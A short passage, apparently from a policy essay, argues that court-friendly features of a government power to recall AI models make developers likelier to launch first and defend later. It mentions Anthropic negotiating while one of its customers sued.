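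Most of the features of a recall power that would satisfy a court also make developers less likely to ask permission. Clear standards, a burden of proof on the government and quick review make it easier to launch first and defend the decision later. But courts can protect developers only if someone sues. In June, Anthropic negotiated, and one of its customers went to court.
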